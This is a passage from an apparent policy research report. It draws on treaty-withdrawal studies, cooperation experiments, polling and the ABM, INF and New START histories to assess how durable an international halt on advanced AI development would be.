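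Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in the Senate. The estimated chance that a typical agreement would end within the period was 15% if it was a treaty and 50% if it was an executive agreement. When the president had little support in the Senate, a treaty's risk of ending at any given time was about 27% of an executive agreement's. When the president had more support, it was about 31%. Nyarko argues that a president who goes to the trouble of winning over the Senate must be seriously committed to the agreement. But he calls the comparison between weak and strong Senate support preliminary, because no president in this period could pass a treaty without votes from the other party.

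This is good evidence that treaties last longer, but weaker evidence that Senate approval is the cause. Presidents may submit to the Senate only the agreements they already expect to last. In that case, Senate approval would do little to make a fragile agreement last. The same selection affects every count of treaty exits, because governments mostly join treaties they expect to keep.

A treaty that ended in Nyarko's data may still have been a success. The data count the nuclear arms treaty START I as ended, although it expired on schedule in 2009. Nyarko measured duration because compliance is hard to define and harder to compare between, say, a tax treaty and a weapons treaty. If a state secretly violated a treaty but never withdrew, its commitment would therefore look durable in his data.

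The result suggests at least that other governments should trust an American signature on an AI halt more if the Senate has approved the agreement. Senate approval would still be a limited assurance, since presidents withdrew from both the ABM and INF treaties after the Senate had approved them.

### Why states leave, and why others follow

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019), in *Hello, goodbye*, studied why states made about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had diverged from those of the other members, and when other states had already left. Nationalist governments are commonly held to be mainly responsible for withdrawals, but the study found that nationalism was not the key driver.

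If departures encourage more departures, the earlier calculation for a twenty-member halt needs correcting. At the same average exit rate, clustering makes it more likely that nobody leaves in a given decade, but also that several members leave together. An AI halt could probably survive losing one minor member but not several members at once, so clustering makes it more fragile than the average rate implies. The League of Nations lost Germany, Italy, Japan and several other members in the decade before the Second World War. According to Helfer, those withdrawals partly explain why the UN Charter has no exit clause.

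Some states leave a treaty to press for changes rather than to be rid of it. The United States left the ILO in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, in the 1980s for this reason, and eventually returned to both. The Soviet Union and its allies had done much the same in the 1950s. Other exits are hardly voluntary. In the 2000s, the European Union told countries applying for membership to end their investment treaties with the United States, although it later settled for changes to them. Three Caribbean states left human rights agreements in the late 1990s because international rulings had in effect abolished their death penalty.

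States could leave an AI halt for any of these reasons. A temporary exit would harm a halt more than it harms a cultural organization, because a state could finish a training run while it was out and keep the model when it returned.

### What leaving costs

Schmidt studied whether other governments punish a state for leaving a treaty. Ratifying a new treaty with the departing state is a small act of cooperation, so he counted these ratifications before and after each of the 222 first exits. He then compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it.

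In a simplified example from Schmidt, before a state withdraws from a treaty, the treaty's other members join an average of 1.5 treaties to which the departing state already belongs, and non-members join 1. Afterwards, both groups join 0.5. The change among non-members is used to estimate what would have happened among members without the withdrawal, so the estimated effect is (0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1) = −0.5. Schmidt matched the two groups on their earlier cooperation and trade with the departing state, among other characteristics, and checked that their behaviour had followed similar trends before the exit.

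Over the seven years after a withdrawal, members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the state that had left. For an average treaty with about 25 members, this means 339 ratifications instead of 368, or roughly one fewer per member. Non-members did not change their behaviour. The effect was larger when the state that left was a major power or the treaty had many members. Exits from economic and security agreements also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

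Schmidt's main case is France's 1966 withdrawal from an agreement on NATO forces. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials pushed for tougher terms in the negotiations that followed. Non-members mostly kept quiet, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. By 1972, NATO members were joining treaties with France as often as before.

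These results bear on Finke's view that a state would comply with an AI halt mainly out of fear for its reputation. Leaving a treaty does seem to harm a state's relations, but only with fellow members, and a 7.9% drop in new treaties would hardly deter a government that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI. Nine security cases are too few to tell whether other states would react much more strongly to a departure from a halt.

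### Arms control agreements

Arms control agreements resemble an AI halt more than most treaties do, but there are far fewer of them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. It sorts the agreements by the strength of their oversight. In the strongest group, an independent body can verify what states say. In the next, states only report on themselves, and in the one below that, parties can only raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight at all.

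States concluded most agreements with independent verification during a fairly short period. They concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which, New START, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires states to trust each other while they are highly vulnerable to each other, and that the opportunity for this ended after the Cold War.

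The drop is striking, but the explanation is a guess. The essay, which came out of a two-day research event, does not test whether trust caused the agreements or whether verified agreements last longer than unverified ones. A decade without new agreements also does not prove that states had lost interest in verification, because the agreements of the 1990s already covered some of the most important weapons. The count is more useful for showing how unusual an AI halt would be. Most drafts of a halt depend on close inspection of data centres, and governments have agreed to comparable inspections mainly in the last decades of the twentieth century.

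Lippert's 2025 thesis on the control of conventional weapons in Europe, such as tanks, artillery and aircraft, lists 29 agreements, 10 of which are still in force. The other 19 did not all fail. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, led its parties to destroy or convert more than 50,000 weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members responded by suspending the treaty. It had achieved most of the reductions its negotiators wanted before it collapsed.

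An AI halt might have less lasting effect than a treaty that destroyed tanks, because tanks take years to replace, whereas a country can start a postponed training run as soon as the halt ends. The time gained would be worthwhile only if somebody used it, for instance to make progress in safety research.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept international inspections until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to visit two further sites. On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave, blaming American military exercises with South Korea and accusing the inspectors of bias. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended.

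On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving after all. It cited American hostility, including the threat of a pre-emptive attack, and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was responsible for the inspections. It also claimed that only one day of the notice period remained, because the rest had passed in 1993. Other governments objected that a new withdrawal required another three months' notice, and some questioned whether North Korea's reasons met the treaty's standard.

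The other parties never settled North Korea's status under the NPT. The Security Council passed no resolution on the withdrawal in 2003, and at the next NPT meeting the chairman avoided a decision by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself. North Korea had said it would limit its nuclear activities to peaceful purposes for the time being, but it conducted a nuclear test in 2006, and the Security Council then demanded that it retract its withdrawal.

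North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT counts as one exit from a treaty with nearly 190 members, and no other state had left by the end of 2025. The NPT's survival is encouraging for an AI halt because it shows that a treaty can lose a determined violator without collapsing. But North Korea had worked towards a bomb while it was still a member, and had begun its most important preparations before it gave any notice, so its formal membership up to 2003 gave a false picture of compliance.

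### The landmine and cluster munitions conventions

The departures from the landmine convention are a rare case of several states leaving a weapons ban at almost the same time. The convention prohibits anti-personnel mines altogether. A member that wants to leave must give six months' notice and, as Helfer notes, a full explanation of its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

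Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It was the first state to leave that convention. Its government argued that Russia's war against Ukraine had made the region more dangerous and that Lithuania needed every effective means of defence.

| State | Convention | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
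| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine convention. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later, also because of Russia. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

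Ukraine was also a member, but the rule about armed conflict prevented it from leaving. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several members objected. The rule was meant to keep states from abandoning the ban when mines would be most useful to them, but in Ukraine's case it led to a legally doubtful suspension.

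The five states that left the landmine convention did so because of Russia, which had never joined and was using mines extensively in Ukraine. None of the five accused a fellow member of cheating. The United States and China had also never joined the convention. It went so long without exits partly because many of the states with the strongest military interest in mines had stayed out. Finland and Poland hesitated for years and joined only in 2012, when the risk of war with Russia seemed low.

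The cluster munitions convention has the same gap. Wan and colleagues praise how its supporters negotiated it, with a two-year deadline and a voting rule that gave no single state a veto. The process produced a treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign it, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. An AI halt negotiated this way could attract a hundred members, but if a leading AI power stayed outside, the members most exposed to it could still leave.

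The exits were at least slow and public. The five states left the landmine ban nine to eleven months after the first announcements, because their parliaments had to approve the decision before the six months' notice could begin. The members of an AI halt would get less warning if a government could decide on its own and in secret to leave.

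## Experiments on cooperation and on public support for leaving treaties

Experiments can test how one condition affects ordinary people's decisions, while counts of treaty exits cannot show what a state would have done if one condition had been different. Experimenters change one condition at a time and choose at random who faces it. In laboratory games, players pay to avert a shared loss, and in survey experiments, voters judge whether their country should leave an agreement.

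### A game about averting a shared loss

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how groups behave when they don't know where a danger begins. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into forty groups of ten and gave them instructions that didn't mention the climate.

Each of ten players has 20 chips and can put any number of them into a common pool. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool pays 5 cents to each player, whoever contributed it. If the pool contains fewer than 150 chips at the end, every player loses €15. Before contributing, each player proposes a target for the group and pledges a contribution, but neither is binding. They practise five times with changing partners and then play once for money.

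If everyone contributes 15 chips, each player spends €6 of their €11 in chips and receives €7.50 from the pool, finishing with €12.50. If nobody contributes, each player loses €4, which comes out of a separate €20 payment for taking part. If the other nine players each give 15 chips, a player who gives 14 saves a net 95 cents but triggers a €15 loss, so nobody has a reason to give less.

In a second version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and a computerized spinning wheel picked it after the players had contributed. Within that range, each additional chip cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Including the 5 cents each player gets from the pool, contributing a €1 chip returns 20 cents to the contributor and €2 to the group as a whole. The uncertain threshold therefore turns the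 game into a prisoner's dilemma. If all ten players contribute everything, each finishes with €10, but a player who gives nothing while the other nine give everything can expect €17.

Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the size of the loss. The table gives the averages for the ten groups in each version.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Target proposed | Total pledged | Total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
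|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold cut contributions by about half, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold, sixteen gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all four suffered the loss after the wheel was spun. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, but more than three-quarters gave less than their pledge when it was uncertain. Two groups still failed in the first version, where the threshold was known, each because one player gave far less than pledged.

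In an AI halt, the threshold would be the level of capability at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, and nobody knows where that is. The parties could agree on a legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a government that doubts whether a training run twice that size would cause a disaster has little to fear from going slightly over. Fear of catastrophe would then do little to keep governments within the limit, and the parties would have to rely on inspection and penalties.

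Every player in this experiment knew that the loss was worth avoiding, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 that a fair share cost. Governments disagree about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The experiment did not test that kind of doubt, so its result about the size of the loss may not apply to AI.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Cooperation can survive a little uncertainty about the threshold. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when this uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above it. Their laboratory results strongly supported the prediction, and behaviour changed sharply around that level. With the stakes of the 2012 game, the level is a range of about 16 chips, because in a wider range an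 extra €1 chip returns less than it costs the player who gives it. The range in that game was 100 chips.

This suggests that research on where AI becomes dangerous could make a halt more stable, but it might not help until the remaining uncertainty was quite small. Such research would also help the parties lift the halt in steps, since they could raise the cap with less dispute about how close they were to the danger.

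AI may be a harder case than the 2012 game, because players in that game knew the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports an experiment in which uncertainty harmed cooperation most when players knew neither the threshold nor the probability of each possible value. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarises this line of research, reports that groups still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

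### What the games leave out

Players in the 2012 game could not punish each other or leave the group, and they played for money only once. Governments deal with each other for decades, so they can punish cheating later. Barrett and Dannenberg also point to trade restrictions against countries that stay outside an agreement, such as those in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. If the lost trade costs a country more than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as the others do. In the game with an uncertain threshold, a fine of just over 80 cents for each €1 chip withheld would have the same effect, provided the other players gave everything.

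The obvious equivalent for an AI halt is to cut off a violator's supply of advanced chips. This would hurt a country that imports its chips far more than one that makes them.

The earlier experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg review are partly encouraging. Communication works best face to face in a small group, and it also helps when combined with punishment. The leaders of the few states at the frontier of AI could negotiate this way. But in games where every contribution helps a little and there is no threshold to reach, cooperation usually starts fairly high and then declines steadily as the game is repeated. A halt on AI development could likewise hold well in its first year and then weaken.

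Students risking a €15 loss differ from governments facing national defeat or human extinction. Still, the players' answers to a questionnaire showed that they understood the odds, so confusion does not explain why the groups failed. They also contributed far more than the zero that theory predicts for self-interested players, so governments might do worse if they calculate their own advantage more coldly than students do.

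### How Americans respond to a proposal to leave

Elected leaders who want to leave an agreement also have to consider their voters. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports four survey experiments on what Americans think about leaving such organizations. In a preliminary question, 65% preferred to remain in organizations that sometimes fall short, and 35% to withdraw.

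Two of the experiments took place just before the 2020 election. Respondents chose between invented presidential candidates whose policies and personal characteristics varied at random, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each one separately. Favouring withdrawal raised a candidate's support by about 5 percentage points among Republicans, but lowered it by 6 to 10 points among Democrats and 4 to 5 among independents. A president could therefore gain support within their own party by leaving an agreement the party disliked.

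An experiment in 2018 tested whether giving people a reason to leave an international organization affects their support for withdrawal. Respondents read about an economic organization in which the United States had tried to improve its trade position and failed. Some also read a sentence in which analysts said that the organization had reduced national security, increased the harms of globalization or cost too much. Support for withdrawal was 12% without a reason and 25% with one, and the three reasons had about the same effect. This comparison used only 479 respondents.

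The last experiment, with 1,854 respondents, casts some doubt on whether the content of the reason matters. In it, a candidate boasted of having taken the United States out of NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Approval of the policy rose by 0.14 on a four-point scale when the candidate added that these bodies did not advance American interests, and by 0.10 when the candidate gave a reason chosen to be unimportant, that their headquarters needed to move. The difference was not statistically significant, so voters may respond to almost any explanation.

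Either way, the usual exit rule in arms control does little to restrain a leader at home, because a government that invokes the extraordinary-events clause is already giving its voters a national-security reason for leaving. Politicians tend to give reasons of this kind even without the clause. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that more than 90% of the justifications for American withdrawals and threats to withdraw since 1919 appealed to national interests. The 25% figure is therefore a better guide to real cases than the 12%, although real voters would also hear arguments for staying.

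### Polls before real decisions

In early 2019, University of Maryland researchers asked voters whether the United States should leave the INF Treaty, an arms control agreement. The 1,131 registered voters first read a briefing that included the accusations of cheating on both sides, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Overwhelming majority believe U.S. should remain in controversial arms accord*. *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, the summary of the full survey, reports that two-thirds opposed withdrawal. CISSM, the university's security studies centre, reported that a slight majority of Trump voters wanted to stay even after considering a strong argument for leaving. The United States left the treaty later that year.

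New START ended in a similar way. NTI, an advocacy group, helped commission a poll of 1,000 registered voters. NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 91% wanted a new agreement with Russia that would keep or lower the existing limits, and that 85% of Trump voters wanted to accept a Russian proposal to observe the old limits for at least another year. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement, which NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* said nobody had wanted. But the poll measured how many people favoured limits, and a president can safely ignore a large majority that doesn't care very much.

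Support can also divide along party lines once a leader takes a position. The 2019 survey found overwhelming approval in both parties for continuing the moratorium on nuclear testing. After President Trump proposed to resume testing in 2025, YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the U.S. military resuming its testing* (2025), a poll of 3,235 adults, found 46% opposed, 34% in favour and 19% unsure. Republicans supported testing by 60% to 22%, while Democrats opposed it by 65% to 18%, according to *Americans mostly disapprove of Trump's nuclear testing plan*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them does not show how many Republicans changed their minds. The results are still a reason not to rely on bipartisan support for an AI halt in polls taken before any president has tried to join or leave one.

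### The price of approval in the Senate

Most voters do not follow arms control closely. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, cites a poll in which 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START just before the Senate voted on it in December 2010. But CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* cites research showing that public pressure influenced every stage of arms control during the Cold War.

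Kreps and colleagues use a mathematical model and two pairs of treaties, rather than an experiment, to study what a president must offer senators in return for approving a treaty. They leave out voters. In the model, the president knows whether the other country can be trusted to comply, but most senators do not. If a hawkish president proposes arms cuts, senators can infer that the cuts are safe, because a hawk would not want them otherwise. A dovish president might want the cuts even if the other country would cheat, so senators look for reassurance from a colleague who specializes in defence and is usually more hawkish than they are.

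The president can win this specialist's endorsement with concessions, typically more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover. The endorsement remains informative even though everyone knows about the concessions, because the specialist would demand larger ones to endorse an unsafe treaty and the other senators can see how large they were.

The historical cases fit this account. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush won approval for their arms agreements by 88 to 2 and 94 to 0. Jimmy Carter nearly won approval for the SALT II treaty in exchange for higher defence spending, but a series of crises then worsened American views of the Soviet Union. Barack Obama won approval for New START by 71 to 26 after agreeing to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal. Four cases are too few to rule out simple partisanship, which Kreps and colleagues concede is hard to distinguish from hawkishness.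 *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) supports part of their argument with survey experiments, which found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin reconciling with a foreign enemy.

A president known for worrying about AI might have to make similar concessions for a halt, perhaps by funding new chip factories or military AI below the cap. This could win over the Senate, but would also leave the country better prepared to break out of the halt. Kreps and colleagues expect political polarization to increase the concessions needed and to push Democratic presidents towards executive agreements, which are less durable than treaties in Nyarko's data.

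The same reasoning suggests that a leader with a long record of caution about AI could more easily persuade a legislature to lift a halt than one who had opposed it from the start. A leader who had always opposed the halt would want to loosen it whether or not that was safe, so legislators would learn little from the proposal.

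## The end of the ABM, INF and New START treaties

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 under George W. Bush and the INF Treaty in 2019 under Donald Trump, both times without a vote in Congress. New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. These treaties closely resemble an AI halt because they kept two rivals from building weapons that at least one of them could build and came to want.

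### The ABM Treaty and the American exit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against long-range missiles. Each country could protect two small areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but shut down the defenses there within months of finishing them.

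A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Limiting defences therefore removed one reason to build more missiles. The ABM Treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance, and a joint commission dealt with complaints.

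The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Reagan administration protested but stayed in the treaty, and signed the INF Treaty during the dispute. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

In the 1990s, Americans began to worry more about other countries' missiles. North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, and Iran and Iraq had missile programmes. In 1999, the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill that made national missile defence official policy. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the ABM Treaty to allow a limited defence. Russia refused and warned that the plan endangered the whole process of limiting nuclear weapons. George W. Bush also failed to reach an agreement with Vladimir Putin in 2001.

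On 13 December 2001, Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. He cited two extraordinary events: other states and terrorist groups were trying to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and some states were developing missiles to deliver them. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later the United States broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska. Crews had begun clearing the site in the summer of 2001, before the notice, so the notice period delayed the forbidden construction but not the preparations for it.

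The United States first wanted to loosen the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defenses, but that required Russia's consent. It could withdraw without consent, so the limits ended altogether instead of being raised.

Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued Bush two days before the exit took effect, arguing that a president could not end a treaty without Congress. A federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002. He ruled that individual members could not sue over an injury to Congress as a whole and that the dispute was a political question. The Supreme Court had also declined to decide the issue in 1979, when senators challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress can try to settle the matter in advance. In 2023 it passed a law barring a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate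 or an act of Congress, and it could attach a similar condition to an AI halt.

### Russia's response and the end of START II

Putin called the American exit a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia's main formal response concerned START II, which the two countries had signed in January 1993. The treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Such missiles are tempting targets because a single hit destroys several warheads.

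START II had still not entered into force when the United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. The US Senate had approved START II in 1996, but the Russian parliament waited until 2000 and made its entry into force conditional on the United States ratifying a 1997 agreement on which defences against shorter-range missiles the ABM Treaty allowed. The United States never ratified that agreement. The day after the American exit, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The exit ended any hope of the treaty taking effect, although it might never have done so anyway.

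Russia had threatened to do more, saying in 1999 that it would leave the START agreements if the United States deployed a national missile defence. Yet it stayed in START I, the 1991 treaty and the only one in force, until it expired in 2009. In May 2002, Russia also signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of agreements, Bush had at first intended to make reductions without a treaty and agreed to one only after Russia insisted. The new treaty had no inspections and did not specify which warheads the two sides should remove.

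Russia's weakness helps explain its mild response. James Goldgeier and Michael McFaul wrote in 2003 that Bush could threaten to leave because Russia could do nothing about it. A treaty between two states of unequal strength depends heavily on the stronger one still wanting it. The lead in AI could pass from one state to another during a halt, and a state that had accepted the limits as an equal might later no longer need the other side's restraint.

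### Did the exit cause Russia's new weapons?

The United States had five interceptors in Alaska by the end of 2004 and 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. In January 2025, Trump ordered work on a much larger system that the ABM Treaty would have prohibited. The system, now called Golden Dome, would include interceptors in space.

In March 2018, Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty. They included Sarmat, a heavy missile that can carry many warheads, and Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target. They also included a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Putin announced successful tests of both in October 2025.

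The designs support his account, because gliders, cruise missiles and torpedoes can all avoid interceptors built to hit warheads on a predictable path through space. When Russia signed New START in 2010, it attached a statement that the treaty could last only if American missile defences did not grow. The end of START II also left Russia free to keep and build land-based missiles with several warheads.

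Other facts weaken Putin's argument. Soviet engineers began work on the glider that became Avangard in the 1980s, when they were looking for ways around Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield. The ABM Treaty was in force then, so it had not removed the Soviet fear of future defences. Sarmat replaces a Soviet missile that was nearing the end of its life, so Russia would have needed a new one anyway. The Russian arsenal also kept shrinking for years after the US withdrawal, and the 44 American interceptors could not stop an attack by more than a thousand warheads.

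The American exit from the ABM Treaty probably affected the kinds of weapons Russia built more than their number. It removed the legal limit on American missile defences, which gave Russian planners a reason to prepare for a much larger system than the one in Alaska. But even if the treaty had survived, the United States would have continued its research, and Russia would probably have hedged against it. Nobody can test this, and Putin had an obvious interest in presenting his weapons as defensive.

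The same difficulty would arise after an AI halt. A government that resumed large training runs on the day a rival left the agreement might say it was only responding, when it had been preparing for years. Records of chip purchases and research spending during the halt would help others judge that claim.

### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet.

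The INF Treaty had no end date, and a party could leave on six months' notice under the extraordinary-events clause. Inspectors could visit missile sites only until May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty entered into force. From then on, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence.

Russian leaders were complaining about the INF Treaty by the mid-2000s. China, Iran, Pakistan and other countries geographically nearer to Russia than to the United States were free to build the banned missiles. In October 2007, Russia and the United States invited all countries to join the ban, but none of the important missile powers joined.

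In July 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of violating the INF treaty, and it later identified the weapon as a cruise missile called the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had allegedly hidden the violation. The treaty allowed a missile meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from a fixed launcher to ranges beyond 500 kilometres. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

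A developer might evade a cap on AI training runs in a similar way, by carrying out several runs below the cap and combining the results into one model whose total training exceeds it. The rules would have to define when separate runs count as one, and inspectors would need records from all of them.

Russia denied the charge. In January 2019, it displayed what it said was the missile's container and launcher, and gave the maximum range as 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, because seeing the missile on display would tell them little about its range. Russia also made three accusations of its own: that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, that target missiles used in defence tests were themselves banned, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile.

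NATO governments accepted the American charge and rejected the Russian ones. Russia's complaint about the American launchers had some technical basis, because the launchers were adapted from a naval version that does fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment. Inspections might have narrowed that dispute, but the treaty no longer provided for them.

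The Obama administration spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty. Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave it, complaining that it did not include China. John Bolton, by then his national security adviser, had argued in 2014 that the treaty restricted the United States in East Asia but not China. The head of US forces in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's ballistic and cruise missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

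In December 2018, the United States gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance with the INF Treaty. On 2 February 2019, it suspended its own obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its obligations the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, which flew more than 500 kilometres. The test used the type of naval launcher that Russia had complained about, although the Pentagon said that the test set-up differed from the launchers in Romania.

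Russia's violation of the INF Treaty and the American interest in countering China both contributed to the treaty's end, and it's hard to say how much each mattered. The United States had known about the Russian missile for years before it withdrew, so the violation did not make withdrawal inevitable. But China's missiles alone had not persuaded any earlier administration to leave. Russia's cheating made it easier for those who wanted intermediate-range missiles in Asia to win the argument in Washington and keep the support of European allies.

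### Russia's moratorium on deploying the missiles

As the INF Treaty collapsed, Russia tried to keep some of its limits through a voluntary moratorium. In February 2019, Putin said that Russia would not deploy ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges in Europe or elsewhere until American missiles of the same kind appeared in those regions. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020, Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO also held back, and proposed mutual inspections, but the two sides never agreed on any.

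The moratorium's trigger was unclear because Russia did not define "deployment" or say whether a temporary visit for an exercise would count. In April 2024, the US Army took a launcher called Typhon to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. Typhon can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly well over 1,000 kilometres. In July 2024, the United States and Germany agreed to deploy long-range missiles in Germany from 2026.

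In June 2024, Putin said that Russia should resume production of intermediate-range missiles. In November 2024, Russia fired a new one, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025, Russia's foreign ministry announced that the country no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. In December 2025, Russia's defence ministry announced that an Oreshnik unit had begun duty in Belarus.

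Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. A Ukrainian military source said one of the missiles flew over 1,200 kilometres. If that figure is right, Russia's claim that the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres was false.

The moratorium nominally lasted about six and a half years, but it is doubtful how much deployment it prevented. Russia may already have broken it on the first day, and the United States had no suitable missiles ready to deploy for most of the period. A promise to hold back from AI development "as long as others do" would have the same weakness unless it defined which actions by others would end it and gave outsiders some way to check whether those actions had happened.

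### New START and the Russian suspension

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It allowed up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons.

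Either party could leave New START on three months' notice. Otherwise the treaty would run for ten years, until February 2021, with one extension allowed. The first Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that included China and covered shorter-range nuclear weapons, but China refused to take part and Russia would not agree to include those weapons. Joe Biden's administration agreed to the full five-year extension two days before the treaty would have expired.

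Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. On 21 February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He linked the decision to Western support for Ukraine and said that any future talks should take account of British and French nuclear weapons. Russia promised to observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired.

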